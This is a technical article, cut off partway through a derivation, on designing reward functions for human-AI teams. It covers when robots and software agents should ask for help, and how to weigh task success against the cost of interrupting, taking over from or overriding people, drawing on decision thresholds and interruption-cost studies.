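# Reward design for human-AI teams: weighing task success against the cost of human help and intervention

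## Background: one score for a shared task

When a person and a robot or software agent share a task, someone has to decide how much of the person's time the agent may use. One common method is to give the agent a single score after each step, which is higher when the task goes well and lower when the agent uses human help. The rule that assigns this score is the agent's reward function. Engineers train the agent, or plan its behaviour, to maximise the expected total score. Much of the design work is choosing what to subtract for human effort, and how much.

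*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, explores an outdoor site by itself. Now and then it stops at an obstacle or goes back and forth over ground it has already mapped. A supervisor can free it by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to walk to. The supervisor also has to check the objects the robot keeps reporting, accepting or rejecting each one from its picture. A request for help interrupts that checking, but without one the robot may stand still for a long time before the supervisor notices.

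Suppose the reward function counts only task success. If the robot would finish with probability 0.60 alone and 0.61 with help, asking gives the higher expected reward. Because the reward leaves out the supervisor's lost time, any benefit from help, however small, justifies a request. Trained agents move in this direction. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) describes several versions of an agent that acts in a physical setting, each trained with a different number of questions it could ask without penalty. Versions with larger allowances asked more questions and succeeded more often.

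If the penalty for asking is very large, the agent never asks for help. When success is worth 1 and a request carries a penalty of more than 1, asking always lowers the expected score, because help can raise the chance of success by at most 1. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) worked out the effect for a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a pick-and-place task. The arm can act on its own diagnosis of the fault or ask a person one question. A wrong repair carries 10 times the penalty of a retry. If a question carries the same penalty as a retry, the best policy asks whenever the diagnosis has less than an 82% chance of being right; if it carries 10 times that penalty, the best policy never asks.

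A high penalty for asking can delay an agent's questions without stopping them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a software agent that lacks one requirement for its task and can either search for it or ask a busy human. When the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent asks immediately. At 8 it asks after three failed searches, and at 60 after six. It presumably still asks because it cannot finish the task without the missing requirement, whereas the robot arm can always try a repair that might fail.

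### States, policies and returns

Designers usually describe such tasks as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, write it as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{P}, p_0, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states. For the exploring robot, a state would include its position, its speed, nearby obstacles and the time since it last made progress. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and Jiang and colleagues use only two, carry on or request help. $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each next state given only the current state and action. $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward function, and $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about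 a third of an immediate one.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return is the discounted sum of all the rewards in an episode,

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t,$$

and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Help requests only make sense on this longer view. The price of a request falls due immediately, while the benefit may come many steps later, when the robot is out of the dead end.

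If the designers know the transition probabilities, they can compute the best policy directly, which is called planning. Otherwise the agent has to estimate from experience which actions lead to high reward, which is called reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with 134 recorded episodes from a simulator. They added data from a simulated user, a program that stands in for the person, fitted to the behaviour of 27 participants in an earlier study. Their robot cannot observe everything that matters, such as the operator's expertise, so they use a partially observable version of the model in which the policy works from a window of recent observations.

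### The general form

With human effort included, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{task}}_t\Big] - \sum_k \lambda_k \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t n_k(t)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected task reward. In the second, $k$ indexes the kinds of human effort, $n_k(t)$ is the amount of kind $k$ at step $t$ (such as one question or one minute at the joystick), and $\lambda_k$ is the help penalty per unit. The penalty sets how much task reward a unit of help cancels, so if a success is worth 1 and each question carries a penalty of 0.05, twenty questions cancel one success. Only the ratios between the reward and the penalties matter, since multiplying every term by ten doesn't change the best policy. PARADISE, a scheme for scoring spoken-dialogue systems, uses a score of the same form.

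*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest case, with a single penalty $r$ for each time the agent calls for help. The value of a state is $V = S - rM$, where $S$ is the expected success and $M$ is the expected number of calls. Other designs need several penalties. *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) has separate penalties for a robot attempt, a person doing the job, a person doing the job while teaching the robot, and repairing a robot's mistake.

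*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a set of software assistants from 2000 that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group. The first version learned rules from its users' past choices, but those rules ignored the nuisance to other people, and one assistant delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The researchers then switched to a Markov decision process. Its reward combined the value of a user's answer and of the meeting itself with separately weighted penalties for rescheduling, keeping colleagues waiting and contacting the user. A phone message carried a larger penalty than a dialog box on a workstation. As the researchers raised the penalty for contact, the computed policy asked less often. As they raised the penalty for rescheduling, the policy asked more often at first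 and then less often. The assistant could decide alone when that penalty was small and safely rule out rescheduling when it was very large, so the user's opinion was worth the trouble only in between.

A designer does not have to combine task success and human effort into one score. Liu and colleagues state two separate aims, more reward for the robot's own policy and fewer human interventions, without specifying how much reward an intervention is worth. The natural way to present results is then a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, which is the set of outcomes in which task success cannot rise without more human effort. Choosing a weight for human effort amounts to choosing a point on that curve.

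In the Spot study, how the alert policies compare depends heavily on the penalty for each alert and on what the designer counts as effort. Twenty participants each supervised three ten-minute sessions. The robot explored an average of 569 square metres with no alerts, 596 with a fixed rule that raised an alert whenever it stalled, and 678 with the learned policy. The fixed rule raised 17 alerts and the learned policy 10.7. The fixed rule therefore beats having no alerts only if the penalty per alert is less than about 1.6 square metres of exploration, while the learned policy does so up to about 10.

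That calculation counts alerts as the only burden on the supervisor, but the participants' ratings contradict this. On the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire, they gave 51.5 to the sessions without alerts, 43.8 to the fixed rule and 39.5 to the learned policy. They said alerts spared them from watching the robot all the time. A reward function that penalized alerts but not monitoring would therefore have rated the most tiring condition as the least burdensome. There were few participants, and most were novices, but the difference between the learned policy and no alerts was clear ($p = .001$).

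Jiang and colleagues give the robot +1 for each step with exploration progress and −1 for each step without. A request that leads to useful help earns between 6 and 11, depending on the area gained, and an unanswered request earns −1 if the robot then gets moving unaided. This reward penalizes useless requests but does not account for the supervisor's time, so a useful request earns the same whether the supervisor was idle or busy.

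### Three events with one name

Researchers use the word "intervention" for at least three different events, and a penalty does something different in each.

| Event | Who decides | Who bears the cost | What a penalty discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help request: the agent asks for information, guidance or action | The agent | The person who has to stop and respond | Asking, including questions that would have prevented a failure |
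| Takeover: a person steps in unasked and replaces the agent's action | The person | The person, who has to watch as well as act | Agent behaviour that tends to precede a takeover |
| Override: an assistive agent replaces the action of the operator it is helping | The agent | The operator, whose command does not take effect | Correcting the operator, including corrections that would have prevented an accident |

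The agent chooses whether to ask for help, so a penalty on requests directly affects that choice, though the person can still decline a request. In the Spot study, 63% of the learned policy's alerts led to an intervention with measurable progress, compared with 47% of the fixed rule's alerts.

With takeovers the agent has no such direct choice. Liu and colleagues write the behaviour of the whole team as

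$$\pi(\cdot \mid s) = I_H(s)\,\pi_H(\cdot \mid s) + (1 - I_H(s))\,\pi_R(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human's policy, $\pi_R$ the robot's, and $I_H(s)$ equals 1 in states where the human steps in. The robot cannot set $I_H$. It can only learn to stay out of the states where $I_H$ is 1, and which states those are depends on the person's judgement.

The assistant can also intervene on the human, by overriding the user's action with its own. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) defines an indicator that equals 1 whenever the assistant's action differs from the user's. One of its methods sets a help budget, which caps the number of overrides in an episode instead of penalizing each override in the reward. Once the assistant has used up the budget, it can only pass the user's action through.

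One experiment can contain more than one of these events. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot arm collects objects and may ask its supervisor to do a pick by joystick. The supervisor may also interrupt before the arm tries and collect the object unasked. Both take the same human work, which the score counts against the objects collected. But penalizing requests makes the robot ask less, while penalizing interruptions can only push it to give the supervisor less reason to step in. Robot-learning researchers call the two arrangements robot-gated and human-gated control. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) is robot-gated. The robot hands over control when its situation is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely, so its "interventions" are help requests. Min and colleagues use the word even more broadly, for help their agent requests from stronger models or extra computation, with no person involved.

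### Real costs and training signals

Some penalties in a reward formula represent a loss that a person or an organisation actually suffers. Others are extra terms that designers add to the task reward only to help the agent learn, a technique called reward shaping. The two kinds can look identical in the formula. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the penalty should change when the person becomes busier.

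*Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* suggests that in a factory the cost assigned to human work should reflect how efficient the worker is, and the cost assigned to failure should reflect how hard the robot's mistake is to fix. *ThriftyDAgger* adopts a definition of supervisor burden that combines the cost of switching attention to the robot and back with the time spent helping. Such costs are hard to measure. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), a robot interrupted people at work. Their performance on a secondary task dropped only slightly, but they rated the interrupting robot significantly less helpful. A cost based only on lost output would therefore be close to zero, and people would dislike the result.

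Most takeover penalties in robot learning are of the other kind, which does not track the burden on the operator. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) subtracts a fixed amount only at the first moment of a takeover, on the reasoning that the human's own driving is not the agent's fault. A two-second correction therefore receives the same penalty as a two-minute one. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous manipulation, spreads the penalty over the few steps before each takeover. It stops applying penalties after a set number of takeovers per episode so that they do not outweigh the reward for success, though later takeovers presumably tire the operator as much as earlier ones. *RLIF* (2023) needs no task reward because the agent learns only from a negative reward for actions that lead to a takeover. The budget method for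 overrides is an even clearer example, because it penalises attempts to override after the budget has run out, when they can no longer affect the operator.

The call penalty $r$ in Min and colleagues fits neither description well. They start from a budget of allowed calls and adjust $r$ until the expected number of calls meets it, so $r$ reflects how tight the budget is. The confusion matters most when someone treats a return as a measure of how well the team did, which is valid only if the penalties included in the return are real costs.

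### Origins

The older arrangement is supervisory control, in which an operator sets goals and watches while a machine carries them out. In the 1990s, research on adjustable autonomy let the machine vary how much it decided for itself by handing decisions to a person and taking them back. Mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the program or the user can start an exchange, date from the same period. Scerri and colleagues credit Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) with the rule that an agent should hand over a decision when doing so has higher expected utility than deciding alone. Also in 1999, Fong, Thorpe and Baur introduced collaborative control for remotely operated vehicles, in which the robot asked its operator questions, as it might a colleague, and continued with its own plan if no answer came.

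Reinforcement learning used people for a different purpose, as a source of reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes TAMER, which treats a person's feedback as the reward function, and a 2018 method by Saunders and colleagues in which a supervisor blocks catastrophic actions during training, in effect a strong negative reward. In imitation learning, DAgger had an expert supply the right action for situations the learner reached, and HG-DAgger then let the supervisor choose when to take over. *UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that even later systems generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. In its own design, a second learning agent decides when to intervene, makes the correction and returns control, while human takeover remains as a safety backstop.

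## When one request for help is worth its cost

The simplest version of the problem is a single decision. The agent can attempt a task alone, or ask a person for help and then attempt it. Success is worth $V$ and failure loses $L$. The agent succeeds with probability $p$ alone and with probability $q$ after help, and the help costs $c$, which is the help penalty for this one request. Acting alone has an expected value of

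$$pV - (1-p)L,$$

and asking has an expected value of

$$qV - (1-q)L - c.$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $(q-p)(V+L) - c$, so asking pays when

$$(q-p)(V+L) > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < q - \frac{c}{V+L}.$$

An agent that fails misses the gain $V$ and also suffers the loss $L$, so success is worth $V+L$ more than failure. Help raises the chance of success by $q-p$, so it is worth $(q-p)(V+L)$.

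With $V = 10$, $L = 20$ and $q = 0.95$, the stakes $V+L$ are 30, and each extra unit of cost lowers the threshold on $p$ by one thirtieth. The agent should ask when $p$ is below 0.85 at $c = 3$, below 0.75 at $c = 6$, and below 0.45 at $c = 15$. An agent with $p = 0.80$ expects $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ from acting alone. With help it expects 8.5 minus the cost of asking, which is 5.5 at $c = 3$ and 2.5 at $c = 6$, so it should ask at $c = 3$ and act alone at $c = 6$. Once $c$ reaches 28.5, asking brings no net gain even for an agent that is certain to fail alone.

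### Helpers who are wrong or absent

The threshold falls by one percentage point for each percentage point that $q$ falls. If help brings the chance of success to only 0.80, an agent facing a cost of 3 should ask when $p$ is below 0.70.

The rule should use the value of $q$ for the case at hand. An average can mislead, because cases that are hard for the agent may be hard for the person too. Suppose a remote operator's help leads to success 95% of the time overall but only 65% of the time when the camera is dirty, and the robot alone succeeds 60% of the time with a dirty camera. Using the average, a designer would calculate that a question costing 3 gains $0.35 \times 30 - 3 = 7.5$ when the camera is dirty. The correct figure is $0.05 \times 30 - 3 = -1.5$.

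A helper may also fail to answer. Let $a$ be the probability of an answer, and suppose the agent attempts the task alone if none comes. If an unanswered request costs nothing, the threshold stays the same, because the agent loses nothing by trying. Usually there is some cost, since the agent spends time waiting and an alert can distract a person who ignores it. If the full cost $c$ falls due either way, the condition becomes

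$$p < q - \frac{c}{a(V+L)}.$$

With a helper who answers half the time, every request in effect costs twice as much.

| Helper | Ask below, at $c = 3$ | Ask below, at $c = 6$ | Ask below, at $c = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, $q = 0.95$ | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Always answers, $q = 0.80$ | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Answers half the time, $q = 0.95$ | 0.75 | 0.55 | Never ask |

### Chow's rule and errors in the estimate of p

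The same rule appears in research on classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. A classifier with a reject option can decline to label a doubtful item, which then typically goes to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. If a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$, the classifier should reject an item when its most probable category has a probability of $1-c$ or less. This is the threshold above with $V = 0$, $L = 1$ and $q = 1$. Chow's rule therefore assumes that the person who receives the rejected item is never wrong, unless the designer includes that person's mistakes in $c$.

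*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two categories. At a rejection cost of $c = 0.2$, the classifier chooses the positive label if that label's probability is above 0.8, chooses the negative label if it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the item. When $c$ is above 0.5, the classifier never rejects, because the more likely label is right at least half the time. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a cost $c(x)$ that varies from item to item. For help requests, $x$ can include what the person is doing, so the same degree of doubt can justify asking an idle supervisor but not a busy one.

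This analysis assumes that the agent knows $p$, but in practice it has only an estimate. If the agent is miscalibrated, meaning its stated confidence does not match how often it succeeds, it will apply the rule to the wrong value. Suppose $c = 3$, so the threshold is 0.85. An overconfident agent that estimates 0.90 when the truth is 0.70 goes ahead alone and loses an expected 4.5. An underconfident agent that estimates 0.80 when the truth is 0.90 asks needlessly and loses an expected 1.5. When $c$ is small relative to the stakes, overconfidence is worse, because failing to ask can lose up to 25.5, while asking needlessly can lose little more than $c$. At $c = 15$ the two errors are about equally bad.

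A steady bias is easy to correct. If the agent always overestimates by 0.10, raising the threshold on its estimate from 0.85 to 0.95 restores the right decisions. Errors that vary by situation are harder to correct because no single threshold suits them all. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. A robot might likewise need one threshold for grasping and another for navigation. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses optimal rejection through the distance between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones, but a miscalibrated agent lacks the true probabilities needed to compute that distance.

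The estimate's calibration matters most near the threshold, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that when $c = 0.2$, distinguishing a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.96 does not help the classifier, because both are above 0.8.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

So far the agent has had to attempt the task. Many software assistants can also do nothing, and *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out the thresholds for that case. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read a user's incoming email and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted LookOut to do this for the message on the screen. Here $p$ is the probability that the user has a goal $G$, whereas earlier it was the probability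 of success.

Horvitz assigned a utility between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes: acting ($A$) or not acting ($\neg A$), when the user does or doesn't have the goal. Acting has an expected utility of $p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$, and there is a matching expression for not acting. Setting the two equal gives the threshold above which the system should act,

$$p^* = \frac{h}{h + b},$$

where $h = u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)$ is the harm of an unwanted action and $b = u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)$ is the benefit of a wanted one. If the harm is three times the benefit, the system should act only when $p$ is above 0.75.

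Asking the user is a third option, and its utility also depends on whether the user wants the service. Asking is usually less annoying than acting if the user doesn't want the service, but less useful than acting if they do. The system should then do nothing at low $p$, ask at intermediate $p$ and act at high $p$. Suppose the right choice between acting and not acting is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and a question is worth 0.8 in either case. The system should ask when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, the same band that Chow's rule gives at $c = 0.2$. If the user is concentrating on something else and a needless question is worth only 0.6, the band shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.75.

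According to Horvitz, deep concentration on another task lowers the utility of an unwanted action and so raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Horvitz also logged how long users spent on a message before they opened the calendar by hand, found that this time grew with the length of the message, and used the result to postpone LookOut's offers. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service.

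The worked example also changes if the agent can abandon the task for a value of 0. Acting alone is worth $30p - 20$, which is positive only when $p$ is above two thirds. Asking is worth $8.5 - c$. At costs of 3 and 6 nothing changes, because asking is still better than abandoning the task. At $c = 15$ asking is worth −6.5, so the agent should never ask, and it should abandon the task whenever $p$ is below two thirds. The threshold of 0.45 applies only if the agent must attempt the task.

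### What an interruption costs

The cost $c$ includes the time the person spends answering, the time they need to get back into their own work, any mistakes they make after returning, and the annoyance of the interruption. All of these depend on how busy the person is, and only the answering time is easy to measure.

Very short interruptions can cause mistakes. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeatedly cycle through a computer task with seven steps in a fixed order. About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a few characters before continuing. In the first experiment, where interruptions averaged 4.4 seconds, students chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time immediately after an interruption and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%.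 The effect was gone by the second step after the interruption. Students did not make more mistakes in carrying out a correctly chosen step, so the interruptions seem to have disturbed little besides their memory of their place in the sequence.

The harm from a four-percentage-point increase in the error rate depends on what an error leads to. If a skipped step takes ten minutes to fix, each interruption adds an average of 24 seconds of repair time, more than five times the length of the interruption. If a skipped step can injure someone, this part of $c$ could exceed all the others.

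Working time can make interruptions look helpful. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human-resources manager and answer batches of 12 emails. In two of the three batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question they had to answer immediately. Not counting the time spent on the questions, a batch took 22.8 minutes without interruptions, 20.3 minutes with questions about the same subject as the emails, and 20.6 minutes with questions about something else. When interrupted, participants wrote slightly shorter emails and made no more errors.

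Participants also found the work harder when they were interrupted. On a 20-point scale, they rated their stress at 6.9 without interruptions and at more than 9 with them. Frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5, and ratings of effort and time pressure rose too. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. A designer who measured only how long the emails took would conclude that interruptions help, and would give $c$ a negative resumption term.

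The two experiments seem to disagree about errors because they counted different kinds. Mark and colleagues counted mostly spelling mistakes and typos, which do not depend on remembering one's place in a task. The reward should probably include a larger penalty for human error when an agent interrupts someone partway through a checklist than when it interrupts someone answering email.

In ordinary office work the delays look far longer. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) used software to log the activity of 27 people at their own organisation over two weeks, for 2,267 hours in all. Email and instant-message alerts arrived nearly four times an hour. After switching to an email alert, people took an average of 9.5 minutes to return to any of the programs they had left. If they had responded to the alert immediately, they then took another 16.5 minutes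 to become fully active in their earlier task. For instant messages the two figures were about 8 and 11 minutes. After 27% of alerts, people stayed away for more than two hours from the window they had been using. Mark (2008) reported similar field data, in which people resumed 82% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds.

These figures measure elapsed time, much of which was not lost. Mark's informants worked on an average of nearly two other things before returning to the interrupted work. In Iqbal and Horvitz's study, people who switched to email to deal with one alert also read and sent other messages, which they would presumably have done later anyway. Neither set of figures shows how long the same people would have stayed on task without the interruption. Using 23 minutes as the time lost to a question would almost certainly overstate it, while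 the laboratory experiments leave out the temptation to do something else after answering.

The experiment by Mannem and colleagues showed that annoyance is even harder to observe from behaviour. People may also value the interruptions that bother them. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked users to turn off email notifications and found that some then checked their email more often, while others checked it less. The users knew that notifications distracted them but valued knowing about new messages. If $c$ counts only the distraction, the agent will interrupt less often than people want.

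### How the cost changes with what the person is doing

A single value of $c$ cannot cover both an idle supervisor and one who is giving a presentation. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), dealt with this by calculating an expected cost of interruption,

$$\text{ECI} = \sum_j p(A_j \mid E)\, u(D_i, A_j).$$

$A_j$ is a state of attention, such as concentrated solo work, conversation or driving. $E$ is the evidence from the person's computer, calendar, microphone and camera, and $u(D_i, A_j)$ is the cost of an interruption of type $i$ in that state. The researchers obtained these costs by asking users how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption. Suppose someone would pay \$4 to avoid a call during concentrated work and \$0.50 at other times, and the system estimates a 0.6 probability of concentrated work. The expected cost of a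 call is then \$2.60. Among the interruption types in the researchers' own example, a telephone call had the highest expected cost and a small silent picture on the screen had the lowest.

The hard part is recognising the person's state. Horvitz and Apacible recorded two people in their offices for five hours each, and both people then watched the video and labelled every stretch as a low, medium or high cost of interruption. A model trained on most of the data predicted the right label for 73% of the remaining two-second segments for one person and 64% for the other. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 53% and 37%. The model's accuracies probably overstate how well it would do in new sessions, because the researchers drew the test segments at random from the same sessions as the training data. The first person's state changed only 202 times in 9,384 segments,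 so most test segments were nearly identical to adjacent segments in the training data.

The models also transferred badly. Each person's model was right about 30% of the time when applied to the other person, worse than always choosing the most common label. A combined model trained on three people reached 66% for one of the original pair but 55% for the other. Robot researchers have since fitted workload models to the operators of particular machines. The office results come from too few people to show how much such models vary between users in general, since only two were tested, but they are reason enough to check a model on each new person before using it to set $c$.

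### Putting effort and success in one unit

The threshold depends on the ratio $c/(V+L)$, so all three quantities must be in the same unit. Time is the most direct choice. In the worked example, suppose a success saves the person 10 minutes and a failure takes 20 minutes to repair. If a question takes 3 minutes of the person's time, the agent should ask when $p$ is below 0.85. If the person also needs 12 minutes to get back to work, about the time Iqbal and Horvitz measured after some instant messages, $c$ is 15 and the threshold drops to 0.45. Whether the designer counts those 12 minutes matters more than most refinements of the agent's estimate of $p$. Measuring $c$ in time leaves out stress and annoyance, and it treats a minute in the middle of a delicate procedure like a minute of waiting.

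Measuring costs in money makes it possible to include losses that are not measured in minutes, such as damaged goods or a missed delivery. The usual way to convert time is to multiply it by a wage. At \$30 an hour, a 3-minute interruption costs \$1.50. This figure still leaves out most of what a measure in minutes leaves out, because the employer pays the same wage whether the person is idle or overloaded, and pays nothing extra for frustration. If frustrated staff make more mistakes or leave, the organisation bears that cost later, and no calculation for a single request will include it.

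Asking people what they would pay to avoid an interruption can capture annoyance, embarrassment and the demands of the moment. *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* reports that users were comfortable putting dollar values on interruptions. *Bayesphone* (2005), on a system for handling phone calls, describes users stating what they would pay to avoid a ringing phone in states of low, medium and high cost, and assigning one of those states to each meeting in their calendars. But nobody actually pays, so the figures may not match what people would give up in practice. The figures also depend on income, so an agent choosing which of two colleagues to interrupt would tend to pick the poorer one, even if both disliked the interruption equally. People may also consider only the cost to themselves and not the cost to colleagues waiting for their work.

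A designer can also infer the cost from a threshold that the user chooses. LookOut let users set their two thresholds directly, and Horvitz noted that any such choice implies a set of utilities. In the single-decision problem, a threshold $t$ implies a cost of $c = (q-t)(V+L)$. If the stakes $V+L$ are 30 and $q$ is 0.95, a supervisor who wants the agent to ask whenever its chance of success is below 0.90 implies a cost of 1.5. This inferred cost reflects the burden of answering, the supervisor's guess about how useful their help is, and how far they trust the agent's estimate. Someone who distrusts the agent will choose a high threshold, and the designer may mistake that for a low cost of interruption. The same mix of factors affects when a supervisor decides to step in unasked.

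How precisely a designer must estimate $c$ depends on the cases the agent meets. Doubling $c$ from 3 to 6 changes the decision only when $p$ lies between 0.75 and 0.85. If a robot must attempt the task and nearly always has either a 95% or a 40% chance of finishing alone, costs of 3, 6 and 15 all produce the same decisions. A designer can therefore plot the agent's estimates of $p$ first, and measure the cost of interruptions carefully only if many of those estimates fall between the thresholds for the lowest and highest plausible costs.

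## Long tasks: fixed penalties, budgets and self-adjusting penalties

In a long task the agent faces the choice between acting and holding back many times, and each intervention changes the situations that come later. Suppose every intervention carries a penalty of λ. Let $R_1$ be the task reward the agent can expect from now on if it intervenes, and $N_1$ the number of further interventions it can expect after this one. Let $R_0$ and $N_0$ be the same quantities if it holds back. Leaving discounting aside for now, intervening is worth $R_1 - \lambda(1+N_1)$ and holding back is worth $R_0 - \lambda N_0$, so the agent should intervene when

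$$(R_1 - \lambda N_1) - (R_0 - \lambda N_0) > \lambda.$$

The left side is the gain in expected future reward, which already includes the penalties for later interventions. The same condition can be written as

$$R_1 - R_0 > \lambda\,(1 + N_1 - N_0),$$

which gives the task reward an intervention must add once later help is counted.

Take an assistant that helps a person land a small spacecraft, with a penalty of $\lambda = 3$ for each correction. Levelling the craft now would add 2 to the expected task reward, which is too little to justify the penalty. If it also avoids an average of half a correction later, the gain only has to exceed 1.5, so the assistant should act. A correction can also make more help necessary. If it confuses the person and leads to two extra corrections on average, it has to add more than 9 to the expected task reward. A correction that adds only 5 would then be a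 mistake, even though 5 exceeds the penalty for a single correction.

Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) proved in *Timing is Everything* that this rule is optimal for an agent that incurs a penalty each time it acts. Their method, LICRA, trains one policy to propose an action and another to decide whether the action is worth the penalty. Their tests penalized transaction fees and fuel use and involved no people, but separating the two decisions is useful for assistants too. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a pedal, an ordinary learning algorithm seldom outputs exactly zero, so it incurs the fixed penalty at almost every step. In a simulated driving task with such a penalty, LICRA reached an average final score of 2.63, compared with 0.24 for the standard algorithm it was built on. In a spacecraft-landing game, LICRA scored 98.0 against 61.2 when built on one algorithm,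 but only 58.8 against 49.8 when built on another.

### A fixed penalty for every override

*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* compares three ways of limiting an assistant that overrides a video-game player. At each step the assistant observes the game and the player's action $a^h$, then chooses its own action $a^a$. The indicator $I_t$ equals 1 if the two actions differ. The simplest scheme subtracts a fixed amount from the game's reward $r_t$ for each override:

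$$\bar r_t = r_t - \lambda I_t.$$

The researchers illustrated the effect in a small grid world, where the player moves a character towards a goal. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal and −10 for entering a water cell. A move goes as intended 80% of the time; otherwise the character veers to one side or stays put. The simulated player follows a fixed, imperfect set of moves. The researchers trained an assistant at each of six penalties (3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0). At high penalties, the assistant overrode the player only when the next move led into water. As the penalty fell, it intervened in more cells and increasingly steered the character towards the goal.

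The sizes of the rewards explain the order in which these overrides appear. A move into the water has an 80% chance of losing 10, so preventing it is worth about 8, well above the largest penalty. A correction that only shortens the route is worth much less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, reaching the goal in four steps instead of six adds $10(0.9^4 - 0.9^6)$, or about 1.25. If one override saves those two steps, the assistant should make it at $\lambda = 1$ but not at $\lambda = 2$.

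### A budget held in the state

A user may find it easier to say "no more than 50 overrides per game" than to choose a value of λ. The budget scheme adds the number of remaining overrides, $b$, to the state the assistant observes. Each override reduces $b$ by 1 until none are left. The reward becomes

$$r^b_t = r_t - \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if } b = 0 \text{ and } a^a \neq a^h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

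The assistant needs to observe $b$, the number of overrides left, because the best action depends on it. Using an override now means not having it later, so each use carries an implicit penalty equal to the expected future reward with $b$ overrides left minus the expected future reward with $b-1$ left. Suppose the assistant has one override left, and there is a 60% chance that the player will later make an error that reduces the reward by 10 and that only an override can prevent. Keeping the override is then worth 6, so the assistant should not use it on a correction worth 2. On the last step of the game, the override has no future use, so any improvement justifies it. A fixed penalty would subtract the same amount from the reward in both cases.

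The penalty for attempts after the budget runs out is only a training signal, since the game ignores those attempts. Mguni and colleagues also include the number of remaining actions in the state, but their agent can still act after exceeding the limit. They replace its reward with $-\Delta$ from then on, so $\Delta$ has to be large enough to deter the agent from exceeding the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes such penalties in general. An infinite penalty rules out every policy that could break the limit, while a large enough finite one guarantees only that the best policy keeps to the limit on average.

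### A penalty that adjusts itself

The third scheme lets the user set a target rate of overrides and has the training algorithm find λ. It starts from a constrained problem, which is to maximise the expected task reward while keeping the expected number of overrides at or below $c$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t I_t\Big] \le c.$$

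The standard way to handle such a constraint is to multiply the excess by a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the objective. With $c'$ as the target rate per step, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t + \lambda(c' - I_t)\big)\Big].$$

The policy is trained to increase this quantity while λ moves to decrease it. After each step the algorithm applies

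$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \alpha\,(c' - I_t),$$

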